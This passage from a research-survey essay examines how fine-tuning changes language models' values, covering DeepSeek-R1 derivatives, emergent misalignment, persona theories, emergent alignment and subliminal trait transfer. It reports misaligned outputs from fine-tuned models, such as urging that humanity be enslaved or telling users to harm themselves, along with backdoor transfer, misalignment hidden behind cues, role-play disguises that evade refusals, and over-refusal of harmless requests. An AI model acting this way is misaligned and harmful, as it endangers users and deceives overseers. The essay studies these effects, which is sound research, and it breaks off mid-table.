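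Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* ("framework") describes training data in Chinese and English, built on "core values" and on Chinese and foreign law. Each example pairs a safe reply with the reasoning that leads to it, so the data included written reasons for declining, whereas the original R1 usually left its reasoning blank when it declined. The developers trained R1 on these examples, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred behaviour.

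According to Reuters, Huawei claims the model was "nearly 100 percent successful" at defending against common harmful content. Huawei's category includes toxic speech and incitement to crime as well as political content, though "common harmful content" has often been used to mean political content alone. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, counts 14 types of threat. When testers disguised their requests, for instance as role-play, the success rate fell to about 40 per cent.

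Huawei also reported an overall score of 83 per cent, 8 to 15 per cent higher than several other models, including the original R1. That puts R1's score between 68 and 77 per cent, depending on whether Huawei meant percentage points or a relative difference. By this measure, the retraining strengthened a tendency R1 already had, and the retrained model still failed about one time in six.

These are mostly the makers' own measurements, and the makers define success in incompatible ways. The same answer about Tiananmen Square could count as a success for Microsoft and a failure for Huawei. Perplexity uses the word censorship for behaviour similar to what Huawei calls safety. None of their tests asked all three derivatives the same questions, so the figures can't show which retraining worked better. They are reasonable evidence, though, that each maker moved R1 in the direction it intended.

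### Did the parent's silence pass on?

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller descendants of its own, which it had distilled from R1 into four Qwen models and two Llama models using about 800,000 samples. Naseh and colleagues tested all six, along with several other models, on their 10,030 prompts.

| Model | Relation to R1 | Prompts censored |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | the original | 100% (by selection) |
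| DeepSeek-V3 | earlier DeepSeek model that contributed to R1's training | 13.4% |
| Five distilled models, 1.5 to 32 billion weights | Qwen or Llama weights trained on R1's outputs | 0.25–0.30% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama weights trained on R1's outputs | 0.15% |
| R1-1776 | R1's weights, retrained by Perplexity | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba's own reasoning model | 0.13% |

On these prompts, the distilled models inherited almost none of the parent's political behaviour. They censored about as rarely as QwQ-32B, a Chinese model from Alibaba. (Alibaba's hosted version of QwQ was much stricter than the downloadable one, so it too had a filter.) Most of the distilled models' few refusals concerned Tiananmen Square, so Naseh and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek's distillation data had accidentally included a handful of censored answers.

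They then tested whether distillation can pass on such behaviour. They added some of R1's replies about Taiwan to a 1,000-example set for teaching reasoning, and trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture. With 30 added examples, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests changed little. With ten, it censored 82 per cent, or 98.5 per cent if all ten used the same refusal sentence.

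So R1's silence can pass to a student very easily, and its near-absence from DeepSeek's six models probably reflects what DeepSeek put in the training set. But as the researchers added more Taiwan examples, the model also censored more questions on other Chinese political topics and more often skipped its reasoning on unrelated questions about biology, chemistry and physics.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about the 70-billion-weight Llama model. They ran an automated search that uses each refused topic to find others to try, and counted a topic as refused if at least half of six requests about it failed. In this search, DeepSeek's version refused requests on Taiwan, human rights, censorship and several other political subjects, while Meta's original Llama-3.3-70B refused none of them.

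Part of the disagreement must come from the methods. Rager and colleagues searched for refusals and reported their topics, whereas Naseh and colleagues measured the rate of censorship on a fixed set of English questions, mostly from social media. But 15 censored answers in 10,030 is so low a rate that the teams may also have run the model differently. Fortune's observation that small local versions censored "far less consistent[ly]" than the app falls between the two results. The safest conclusion is that some of R1's political refusals passed to the Llama model, but many ordinary questions did not trigger them.

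### What the retrainings left alone

Every maker reported that its model kept R1's reasoning ability. Perplexity and Microsoft found their models on a par with R1, and Huawei put the loss at under 1 per cent. Microsoft also found that Perplexity's R1-1776 did significantly worse than R1 on a test of mathematics in Chinese. Microsoft had an interest in finding flaws in a rival's model, but such a drop would be an awkward side effect of retraining aimed at Chinese politics. Perplexity's statement that the retraining had "no impact" on core reasoning may be too strong.

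Much of R1's manner survived as well. When asked about cars that are easy to steal, in one of Microsoft's examples, R1 and R1-1776 named the same three groups of vehicles in a different order but under nearly the same headings, and both opened by stressing that the information was meant to raise awareness. Perplexity's 40,000 prompts on Chinese censorship would not have taught R1-1776 that list, so it almost certainly came from R1. MAI-DS-R1 declined to give instructions but still discussed the weaknesses of older cars in similar terms. Microsoft warns in its model card that the model may also retain R1's cultural and demographic biases.

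Hugging Face's page for R1-1776 lists 11 fine-tunes, 12 quantized versions, an adapter and a merge. Their makers started with a model that has DeepSeek's reasoning and style but political answers from Perplexity that nobody outside the company can trace.

### A removable layer, or R1's character?

Accounts of these retrainings differ on what R1's original values were. Some describe its political answers as a layer on top of an otherwise neutral model, which Perplexity removed. Others describe the answers as part of R1's character, and say Perplexity produced a model with a different character. Both descriptions have consequences that can be checked against the evidence.

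Considerable evidence supports the idea of a layer. R1's weights held detailed information about events that it declined to discuss. Bau Lab's *Auditing AI Bias* describes this as a "wide gulf" between what an AI says and what it knows. R1 could summarize a banned article but would not answer questions about it. By changing only the prompt, Naseh and colleagues got the unmodified R1 to answer nearly 98 per cent of the questions it had censored.

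If Perplexity had merely removed a layer, R1-1776 should answer much as R1 does once someone gets it to answer. Naseh and colleagues asked other models which of the two gave more accurate answers to 600 prompts. GPT-4.1 chose R1's answer 58 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's o3 chose it 62.5 per cent. In one case, R1-1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false.

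The comparison relied entirely on AI judges, and they had to pick a winner every time, which can make small differences look large. Still, Perplexity's training taught R1-1776 new answers, some of which may have been worse than those R1 could already give, so the model does not seem to be just R1 with something removed. Naseh and colleagues also found that R1's answers were closer than R1-1776's to those of OpenAI's o3-mini-high in 70 per cent of cases. They treat o3-mini-high as relatively unbiased, but this result mainly shows how closely each model resembles it.

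Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, gives a general reason to expect this. He lists the "removable safety filter on a neutral core" as a common mistake. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so there is no separate part to remove. Anyone who downloaded R1's weights left behind the filter in DeepSeek's app, but the political answers were in the weights themselves and could not be removed that way. The rest of R1 was not neutral either, since it had habits about scams, copyright and much else that DeepSeek had trained in or failed to train out.

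Rager and colleagues found stronger evidence that retraining had not removed the censorship. They examined the 70-billion-weight R1-1776, which Perplexity had made by retraining DeepSeek's Llama-based model. At the usual 16 bits per weight, the model answered freely, but an 8-bit quantized copy refused ten clusters of political topics. When asked about Tiananmen, the copy left its reasoning blank and gave R1's old apology almost word for word. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's own API had been running the quantized version. Perplexity fixed this by 8 April 2025.

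Rager and colleagues did not establish why rounding had this effect, but simple arithmetic suggests one possibility. Suppose that retraining shifts a weight by $\delta$ and that quantization rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of $\Delta$. If the original weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, and $\delta$ is smaller than $\Delta$, the chance that the shift alters the rounded value is

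$$P(\text{rounded value changes}) = \frac{|\delta|}{\Delta}$$

When a typical shift is a tenth of a rounding step, nine in ten weights in the quantized child are identical to those in its quantized parent. The remaining tenth change by a whole step, so the effect of retraining is preserved on average, but much more coarsely. This could weaken a behaviour that depended on many small, coordinated changes and let the parent's old response return. Whatever the cause, the retraining had suppressed that response without removing it from the model.

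*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs’ Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2025) supports the same conclusion for a different set of values. It reports that the training behind reasoning models such as the R1 series often makes them behave more harmfully than the models they started from. As its title indicates, it treats the older safeguards as hidden and recoverable. Here DeepSeek is the downstream developer, and its training obscured the values of another developer's model.

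There is some reason to count R1's political answers as part of its character. They were stable in the sense that they appeared across dozens of topics and, less reliably, across languages. The 13.4 per cent rate in DeepSeek-V3 suggests that some of the tendency predates R1, and the selection of prompts makes the increase between the two models look larger than it was. The spillover in the Taiwan experiment also shows that such a habit can spread beyond the subject on which a model learns it.

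But a character should show in more than one kind of task, and R1's political caution disappeared when it summarized a text instead of answering a question. The caution was also largely independent of R1's other habits. Perplexity changed it without making the model more careful about scams, and Microsoft needed a separate batch of examples to improve that. Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained the political behaviour in the opposite direction and reported little loss in reasoning. If R1's abilities had depended on its politics, at least one of these retrainings should have damaged them more.

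"Habit" is therefore a better word than "layer" or "character". DeepSeek had trained R1 to respond in a particular way to a particular kind of question. Others could weaken or strengthen that response with a fraction of the effort that went into the model, but they did so by training new responses over it, and the original sometimes reappeared.

### "Learned, not inherited"

A year after MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft was promoting a reasoning model that it says it trained from the ground up, without distillation from other firms' models (*Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, updated August 2026). The company argues that capabilities "should be learned, not inherited". It says that inheriting them is faster, but that an imitator remains tied to its teacher's design choices, is harder to steer and adapts poorly to new situations. It also argues that developers who cannot account for what shaped a model cannot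 fully understand its behaviour or credibly improve it.

MAI-DS-R1 had depended on another firm's model through both R1's weights and the answers R1 helped to write. Microsoft AI does not present the new approach as a lesson from that project, and it has commercial reasons for the approach because it is selling traceable data to business customers.

The DeepSeek cases support the argument about traceability better than the one about imitation. The distilled models acquired much of R1's reasoning ability but very little of its politics, at least on ordinary English questions, so distillation does not always pass on a teacher model's politics. But adding 30 examples to a set of 1,000 was enough to make a Qwen model repeat R1's position on Taiwan, and it hardly changed the test scores a developer would normally check.

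## Narrow fine-tuning that changes a model's whole character

Perplexity, Microsoft and Huawei each changed R1 roughly as they intended. Other fine-tuners have changed values that they were not training. Betley, Warncke and colleagues, who reported their work in 2025 and again in *Nature* in January 2026, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it also gave misaligned answers (harmful, deceitful or hostile to people) about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. When asked for philosophical reflections, the retrained model answered that humanity should be enslaved to AI. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All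 Misalignment Is Alike* that it also told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence to make quick cash.

Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. GPT-4o is a closed model, but Nature Asia reports that they also found the effect in an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

A model with emergent misalignment produces harmful content in response to innocent questions, whereas a model that has lost its safeguards complies with harmful requests it used to refuse. Domingues and colleagues count a case as emergent misalignment only if fine-tuning caused the change, both the question and the harmful content lie outside the training subject, and the model has not simply become less capable. Sushi-Coder, the Qwen derivative that refused far fewer harmful requests in Han and Takahashi's tests, would not clearly qualify, because its general ability fell even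 further than its safety score.

### Wrong answers and odd tastes

Insecure code is only one of the triggers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions per subject, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers in any subject made the model broadly misaligned, more so than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The degree of misalignment was similar across subjects, which the researchers attributed to generating all the data the same way, so the eight results are not independent confirmations.

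Turner and colleagues (2025) built training sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Other researchers now use these sets to produce the effect in open models. According to Domingues and colleagues, the effect appears across model families and sizes, even when the fine-tuner adds only a single LoRA correction of rank 1, the lowest possible. For a table of 16.8 million weights, that correction contains 8,192 numbers. A derivative's weights can therefore be almost identical to its parent's even though it behaves quite differently.

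Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also produce some misalignment. One such training set consists of unpopular aesthetic preferences. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) quotes an answer from it: "I have a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos." Someone who published a derivative trained on such answers would have little reason to check whether it had become hostile to people.

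### A cast of characters in the weights

A popular explanation is that pretraining leaves a model able to play many characters and fine-tuning changes which one it plays. To predict the next word of a novel, a fraudulent email or a doctor's letter, a model has to imitate whoever wrote it. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, call this the persona selection model, following Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic. On this account, one of the characters is a generic helpful assistant, and post-training mostly brings it out and refines it.

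A simplified calculation shows how a few narrow examples could have such broad effects. Suppose the model's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a blend of what each character $c$ would write:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

Suppose also that training data $D$ act on the blend as evidence would:

$$p(c \mid D) \propto p(c)\, p(D \mid c)$$

Say the helpful assistant starts with odds of 999 to 1 over a malicious one, and the malicious character is twice as likely to give each insecure answer. Ten such examples multiply the odds of the malicious character by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, which makes the two about equally likely. The malicious character then answers about half of all questions, including those about marriage or money, because the probability of each character, $p(c)$, does not depend on the subject.

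The same calculation suggests that the purpose of the code should matter. If a user asks for a program with a security hole to show to a computer security class, a helpful assistant would also write it. The example is then about as likely from either character, so it hardly changes the odds. Domingues and colleagues note that Betley and colleagues also attribute the effect to the intent or context implied by the training data. If Betley and colleagues are right, two derivatives could learn identical code and end up with different characters because the users in their training data gave different reasons for wanting it.

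Real training does not compute this sum. Betley and colleagues used 6,000 examples, which by this sum would have replaced the assistant entirely, yet their model still answered most questions normally. Better evidence for the persona account comes from models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many separate features, to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. According to Li and colleagues, who doubt the persona account, Wang and colleagues found "misaligned persona features" that could steer the misaligned behaviour. If something like a character shaped the answers, one would expect to find a feature that affects behaviour across subjects.

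### How far the new character reaches

If fine-tuning swapped one character for another, the change should show equally on every subject. Li and colleagues tested this on six open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families, in 12 combinations of model and training set. Before any harmful training, they recorded each model's internal activity on the training prompts and averaged it to find a central point. They then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that point:

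$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x), \bar h_{\text{train}}\big)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activity the prompt produces and $\bar h_{\text{train}}$ is the average over the training prompts. GPT-5.4 rated how evil each of the fine-tuned models' answers was. In all 12 combinations, prompts closer to the training data drew answers rated as more evil. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before the harmful training.

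The researchers reported each model's best-correlating layer and averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the link is probably weaker for any single prompt. The judge's ratings also agreed only moderately with human ones (a correlation of 0.60). But a chance pattern is unlikely to appear in all 12 combinations and be nearly absent beforehand.

Li and colleagues also prompted models to play an evil character, without retraining them. These models behaved equally badly however far a question was from the fine-tuning data in subject and style, whereas fine-tuned models behaved worst close to that data. This difference is the strongest evidence against a wholesale switch in character.

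The style of the training examples considerably affects how much misalignment fine-tuning produces. The researchers rewrote bad medical advice as requests for small programs and insecure code as requests for advice, keeping the content the same. Advice produced more misalignment than code, and changing the format cut the rate by 52.5 per cent on average. The usual test questions resemble requests for advice more than requests for code, so any reported rate depends partly on how closely the training examples resemble the test.

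There also seems to be more than one kind of bad character, although earlier work had suggested that misaligned models all shift in much the same internal direction. In Olmo, Li and colleagues found that the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but that those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. Behaviour also varies. Domingues and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues' observation that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice tend to recommend harmful things directly.

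These results are easier to reconcile with many personas in the weights than with a single evil one, and each persona seems more likely to appear in some settings than in others. "Character" is still a reasonable word for what changes, since the new tendencies extend well beyond the training examples, but the change is rarely as complete as the word suggests.

### Is the effect an artefact of the questions?

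Sceptics can point out that the 20 per cent figure comes from selected questions. Betley and colleagues' original evaluation, which many later researchers reused, had only eight questions. Domingues and colleagues list further problems. Dickson (2025) found that the rate depends heavily on the required answer format. Gupta and colleagues (2026) rescored identical answers with different AI judges and thresholds and got substantially different rates. They also found that the usual method does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

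Domingues and colleagues designed their benchmark to address these problems. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets known to cause the effect, and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination, flattery and hostility to humanity. For each model, they removed items on the subject it had been fine-tuned on. Two AI judges from different makers scored the answers, and the researchers measured coherence and ability separately. For 12 of the 13 data sets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls scored close to zero for bad behaviour, which suggests that neither fine-tuning itself nor the test prompts caused it.

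This is good evidence that the bad answers in the training data cause the effect. But the researchers trained each model only once on each data set, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs. They also found that models that misbehaved at nearly the same overall rate could do so in quite different ways, so a single percentage may not distinguish a model that flatters its users from one that endangers them.

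The 2026 work narrows the original claim more than it refutes it. The effect recurs across models and data sets, but its size depends on the questions, the judge and the format of the training data. None of the published rates estimates how often an ordinary user would get a misaligned answer. Even Li and colleagues' larger set leaves out most everyday requests. They started with 2,000 prompts from a public chatbot site and kept only the 822 on which a small model, instructed to be evil, gave a clearly evil answer. The 59 per cent they excluded offered little opportunity for such an answer.

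### Undoing the change

On the persona account, the helpful assistant is still in the weights after harmful fine-tuning, and good examples should bring it back with fairly little training. Published attempts at prevention and repair have had mixed results. Domingues and colleagues report that constraints on training, including some designed for LoRA, reduce emergent misalignment without eliminating it. Some interventions only hide it. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found models that passed standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained certain cues from their training context. Similarly, R1's stock apology about Tiananmen returned when Perplexity's retrained model was quantized, which is another reason not to judge a repair by one set of tests.

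Editing a model's internal activity is another option. Li and colleagues reduced the misalignment of their medical model by removing the direction they had found in it. Removing the direction from a different training set made the misalignment worse, so someone repairing a stranger's derivative may need to know what it was trained on. Derivatives' pages often leave this out.

### Good examples spread too

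Del Pinal and colleagues looked for the reverse effect, which they call emergent alignment. They first trained Mistral-7B to follow instructions, without any safety training. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 92.1 per cent of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench.

They then wrote four short constitutions. Three drew on major ethical theories: consequentialism (which judges acts by their results), deontology (which holds that some duties apply whatever the results), and virtue ethics (which starts from good character). The fourth drew on Aristotle's account of natural slaves and told the model to serve human goals and let people choose them. Another model, Hermes 3, criticized and rewrote the obliging model's answers to fit each constitution. The researchers trained each new derivative on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 of these rewritten safety examples. In the narrow versions,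 all 500 safety examples concerned either harassment or illegal acts, and the researchers removed any that overlapped with a category reserved for the test.

The table gives the percentage of harmful answers that Del Pinal and colleagues recorded. Its last two columns cover only categories absent from the training.

| Constitution | All requests, broad training | All requests, harassment only | All requests, illegal acts only | Chemical and biological requests, after harassment only | Misinformation requests, after illegal acts only |
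|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the obliging model) | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 97.6 | 90.7 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 31.9 | 24.4 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 36.7 | 15.2 |
| Virtue | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 | 44.3 | 13.3 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 44.3 | 28.9 |

Learning to decline requests for help with harassment more than halved harmful answers about chemical and biological dangers. But the improvement was smaller on topics further from harassment, much as misalignment was weaker further from the training topic in Li and colleagues' experiments. After the harassment training, the consequentialist model gave harmful answers to 2.9 per cent of harassment requests and 31.9 per cent of chemical and biological ones.

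The models may instead have learned to refuse anything that sounded bad. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The 500 helpful examples and the many harmful requests that the narrow models still answered make blanket refusal less likely. A proper check would also test harmless requests that sound risky. Han and Takahashi found that all four of their Qwen derivatives got worse on such requests.

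Del Pinal and colleagues ran a second test to show that each constitution produced its own ethical character and not just a generic good assistant. They asked the models whether they would endorse 360 statements about ethics. The obliging model had agreed with deontological positions 63 per cent of the time and utilitarian positions 61 per cent. After harassment-only training, the deontological model agreed with deontological positions 96 per cent of the time and utilitarian positions 35 per cent. For the consequentialist model, the figures were 32 and 84 per cent. The subordinate models matched their constitution less clearly.

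This is less of a generalization than it looks, because some of the training answers stated the theory outright. In one example, a user asks how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, and the deontological answer explains that the rightness of an action depends on moral norms and not on its outcomes. A model trained on hundreds of such answers has been taught some deontology directly, so the refusals in untrained categories are better evidence of spread than the endorsements. The subordinate model was the least safe in every version, perhaps because a model trained to take its goals from people has less reason to refuse their requests.

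### Sixty-six values, trained one at a time

Well-intentioned fine-tuning can still have side effects. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured these systematically in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, using 66 values adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The values include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding unnecessary padding and respecting a user's risky choices. The researchers trained separate copies of four pretrained models, two Olmo and two Qwen, on one value each, using either example answers or pairs of better and worse answers. They then tested each copy on thousands of scenarios in which two values conflicted.

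Let $a$ be the model's score on a second value before training on the first, and $a'$ its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. The researchers measured the side effect as

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the remaining gap and counts as 0.5, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.5. When the researchers trained the smaller Qwen model on pairs of answers, it moved by an average of 0.33 on the trained value. On other values it moved up or down by an average of 0.18, and the largest fall was 0.79. The average side effect was thus about half the size of the intended effect, and training on each value produced dozens of side effects.

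Similarity between the written definitions of two values barely predicted how training on one affected the other, with a correlation of only 0.05. The best predictions used the model's internal activity when it applied each value and reached a correlation of 0.45. Liu and colleagues cite a practical example of such an effect from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who found that training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less accurate.

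The side effects also followed a similar pattern in all four base models. The patterns had correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 between different bases trained by the same method, but only 0.60 to 0.69 between copies of the same base trained by different methods. The training method and data therefore affected the pattern more than the base did. All four bases received the same examples for each value, so some of the agreement may come from quirks in those examples rather than from anything the models share.

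### Choosing a character by accident

In these experiments, the base model already contains the characters, and the fine-tuner selects among them. Betley and colleagues' examples taught GPT-4o to write insecure code but did not teach it to argue for human enslavement. The model must have learned the material for that argument earlier, most likely in pretraining. But it did not make the argument in their tests until they retrained it, so the original training alone does not explain the descendant's answer either.

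A parent can also teach a child more than they intended, for example by cheating at cards in front of them. The comparison is closer here than for the models whose politics changed how they stirred a pot, since people also infer a character from a few dishonest acts. But a child who learns to cheat at cards still has years of other habits, and other people around them. A fine-tuner can produce a broadly different derivative from a few thousand examples in one subject, then publish it without testing it on any other subject.

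Liu and colleagues' results complicate the idea that a base passes on a distinctive set of characters. If Olmo and Qwen models respond to the same lesson in much the same way, much of what they pass on may come from the human writing that both makers used, and a descendant's character is weaker evidence of which company trained its ancestor. Graham and colleagues' results suggest that bases do differ, since the same political examples moved GPT-4.1 much further than Gemma-3. The two findings are compatible if bases differ mainly in how far their values move and less in which values move together.

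Fine-tuners can foresee some side effects of training, which matters for blame. Li et al. and Liu et al. both based their predictions on measurements of a model before the training in question, and a downstream developer with open weights could do the same. But at a correlation of 0.45, the forecast would still miss many of the values that change, so the developer would also have to test the finished model on subjects the fine-tuning didn't cover.

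## Traits that pass between models with a common ancestor

A careful reader would be suspicious of training data that contained insecure code or bad medical advice. In 2025, and again in *Nature* in April 2026, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a case in which reading the data gives no warning. They instructed a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second copy of the model on the lists. According to MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026), the second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent without that training.

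Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. The effect is strong between copies of one base model and weak or absent between most unrelated models, which is evidence that common descent affects what a model learns.

### The experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure for open-weight models. They tell a teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then ask it to continue a list such as 378, 232, 489, 550 with more three-digit numbers. They keep 10,000 replies that contain only three-digit numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student on these replies. The student is a fresh copy of the same model that never receives the instruction about cats. Finally, they ask the student 50 questions, 100 times each. When the transfer works, the answers include "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

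Harmful traits can pass in the same way. MeteoWeb reports that Cloud and colleagues also used misaligned teachers, and removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 911. The students still encouraged violence and crime, and one of their replies became the headline of Hughes's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (2026). *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect to learned skills and to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular cue sets off.

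Training on numbers does not produce the trait by itself. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained control students on numbers from a teacher given a neutral instruction, and the students' internal activity hardly shifted in the direction of the trait. Models also don't seem to pick up the trait just by reading the numbers. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ eğitiminde "bulaşı" sorunu*, showing a model the teacher's outputs without training on them had no effect. The same article reports the central result, that the traits did not pass when teacher and student came from different base models.

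### Why a common starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues explained the result with a theorem about a single training step, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out its core. Let $f(\theta)$ be the outputs that a model with weights $\theta$ computes for some batch of inputs. The student starts at $\theta_0$. The teacher started there too, but acquiring the trait moved it a short way to $\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the direction of the move and $\varepsilon$ is small. Let $J$ be the table of sensitivities at $\theta_0$, which records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The gap between the two models' outputs is then approximately

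$$f(\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta) - f(\theta_0) \approx \varepsilon J\Delta$$

The student trains to shrink half the square of this gap. One small step of size $\eta$ moves its weights by

$$\delta = \eta\varepsilon J^\top J\Delta$$

To see whether this step goes towards the teacher, take its inner product with $\Delta$:

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\varepsilon\,\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta = \eta\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

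A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are, even random numbers.

Whether moving towards the teacher's weights makes the student like owls depends on how the teacher came to like them. Suppose the teacher did so through one small training step that reduced a loss $L$, where $L$ is low when the model gives owl-loving answers. Then $\Delta = -\nabla L(\theta_0)$, and the student's step $\delta$ changes $L$ by about $\nabla L \cdot \delta = -\Delta \cdot \delta$, which is zero or negative. The student's answers become more owl-loving or stay as they were, although nothing in its training concerned owls.

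Suppose a toy model has two weights. Its liking for owls grows with the first weight, and the numbers it writes grow with the sum of the two. Teaching it to love owls raises the first weight, so its numbers also get larger. A student whose weights work the same way can copy the larger numbers only by raising the sum, and gradient descent does this by raising both weights equally. The student therefore picks up some of the teacher's liking for owls, but its second weight also rises, although the teacher's never changed. In an unrelated student, the numbers might instead grow with the second weight minus the first. Copying the larger numbers would then lower its first weight, so it would end up liking owls less.

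### What one step leaves out

The theorem assumes that the teacher and student share a starting point, that the teacher has not moved far from it, and that the student takes one small step. It doesn't determine how far the student moves. If the chosen outputs are insensitive to the teacher's change, $J\Delta$ is zero and nothing passes to the student. Zhang and Chen trained small image classifiers to confuse trousers with sandals, then had students copy only the classifiers' outputs on handwritten digits. Two convolutional networks passed on almost none of the confusion, while a narrow fully connected network passed on about 41 per cent.

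Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and the sensitivities change along the way. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the pull towards the teacher persists. Their teacher learned to recognize digits using ten of its outputs. It also had three spare outputs with no assigned meaning, and the student learned only to match these, on images of random noise. The student still recognized real digits 55 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

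Kitkana and Arora then compared each of the student's steps with the direction that would have improved its digit recognition. The two agreed on 78 per cent of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When the researchers removed the part of each step that agreed, digit recognition fell to 10 per cent, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. In this small network, the whole effect depended on that slight but persistent agreement. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the algebra to a teacher that trains for many steps. Its equations still contain a helpful component, but they also contain other terms whose direction is not guaranteed.

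As Zhang and Chen moved the teacher further from the common starting point, the student at first learned more, because the signal was clearer, and then less, because the approximation behind the theorem no longer held. If language models behave similarly, two heavily retrained derivatives should influence each other less than two that have changed only moderately.

The theorem also does not directly cover the owl experiment, because it is about a teacher with altered weights, while the owl-loving teacher had the original weights and an instruction. Blank and colleagues offer a way to connect the two. They found that such an instruction shifts the model's internal activity by roughly the same amount in the same direction on every prompt, much as a small change in the weights might. When they cancelled this shift while the teacher wrote its numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. When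 they added the shift to a model without the instruction, its numbers passed on the trait. The student had learned a similar shift, and reversing it removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

### Copies, siblings and strangers

The signal seems to depend on quirks of a particular set of weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy version as both teacher and student. The noise hardly changed the model's preferences, but the trait passed more readily. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's reported favourite animal without a teacher, by training it on truly random numbers and leaving selected ones out of the loss. The most effective numbers differed between models, even those with the same training recipe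 but a different random seed or data order.

Models from the same family share many of these quirks. Blank and colleagues tested whether the internal shift for a trait helped a model predict another model's number lists. OLMo's shifts made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's lists. Between OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, which belong to the same family, the shift helped in every combination. The test measured prediction, so it is only indirect evidence that either model would acquire the other's tastes.

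Traits can also pass between models without a common ancestor. Bored Panda's *Scientists Taught AI To Love Owls, Then Discovered Something Disturbing*, a popular account, mentions an exception in the original study for base models that behave very similarly. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found much wider exceptions. They worked mainly with Pythia, a set of small research models that includes versions differing in only one respect, and with several OLMo models. They trained thousands of students under many settings and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every control. The table also gives the typical size of the change, which they calculated only for the students that passed this test.

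| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
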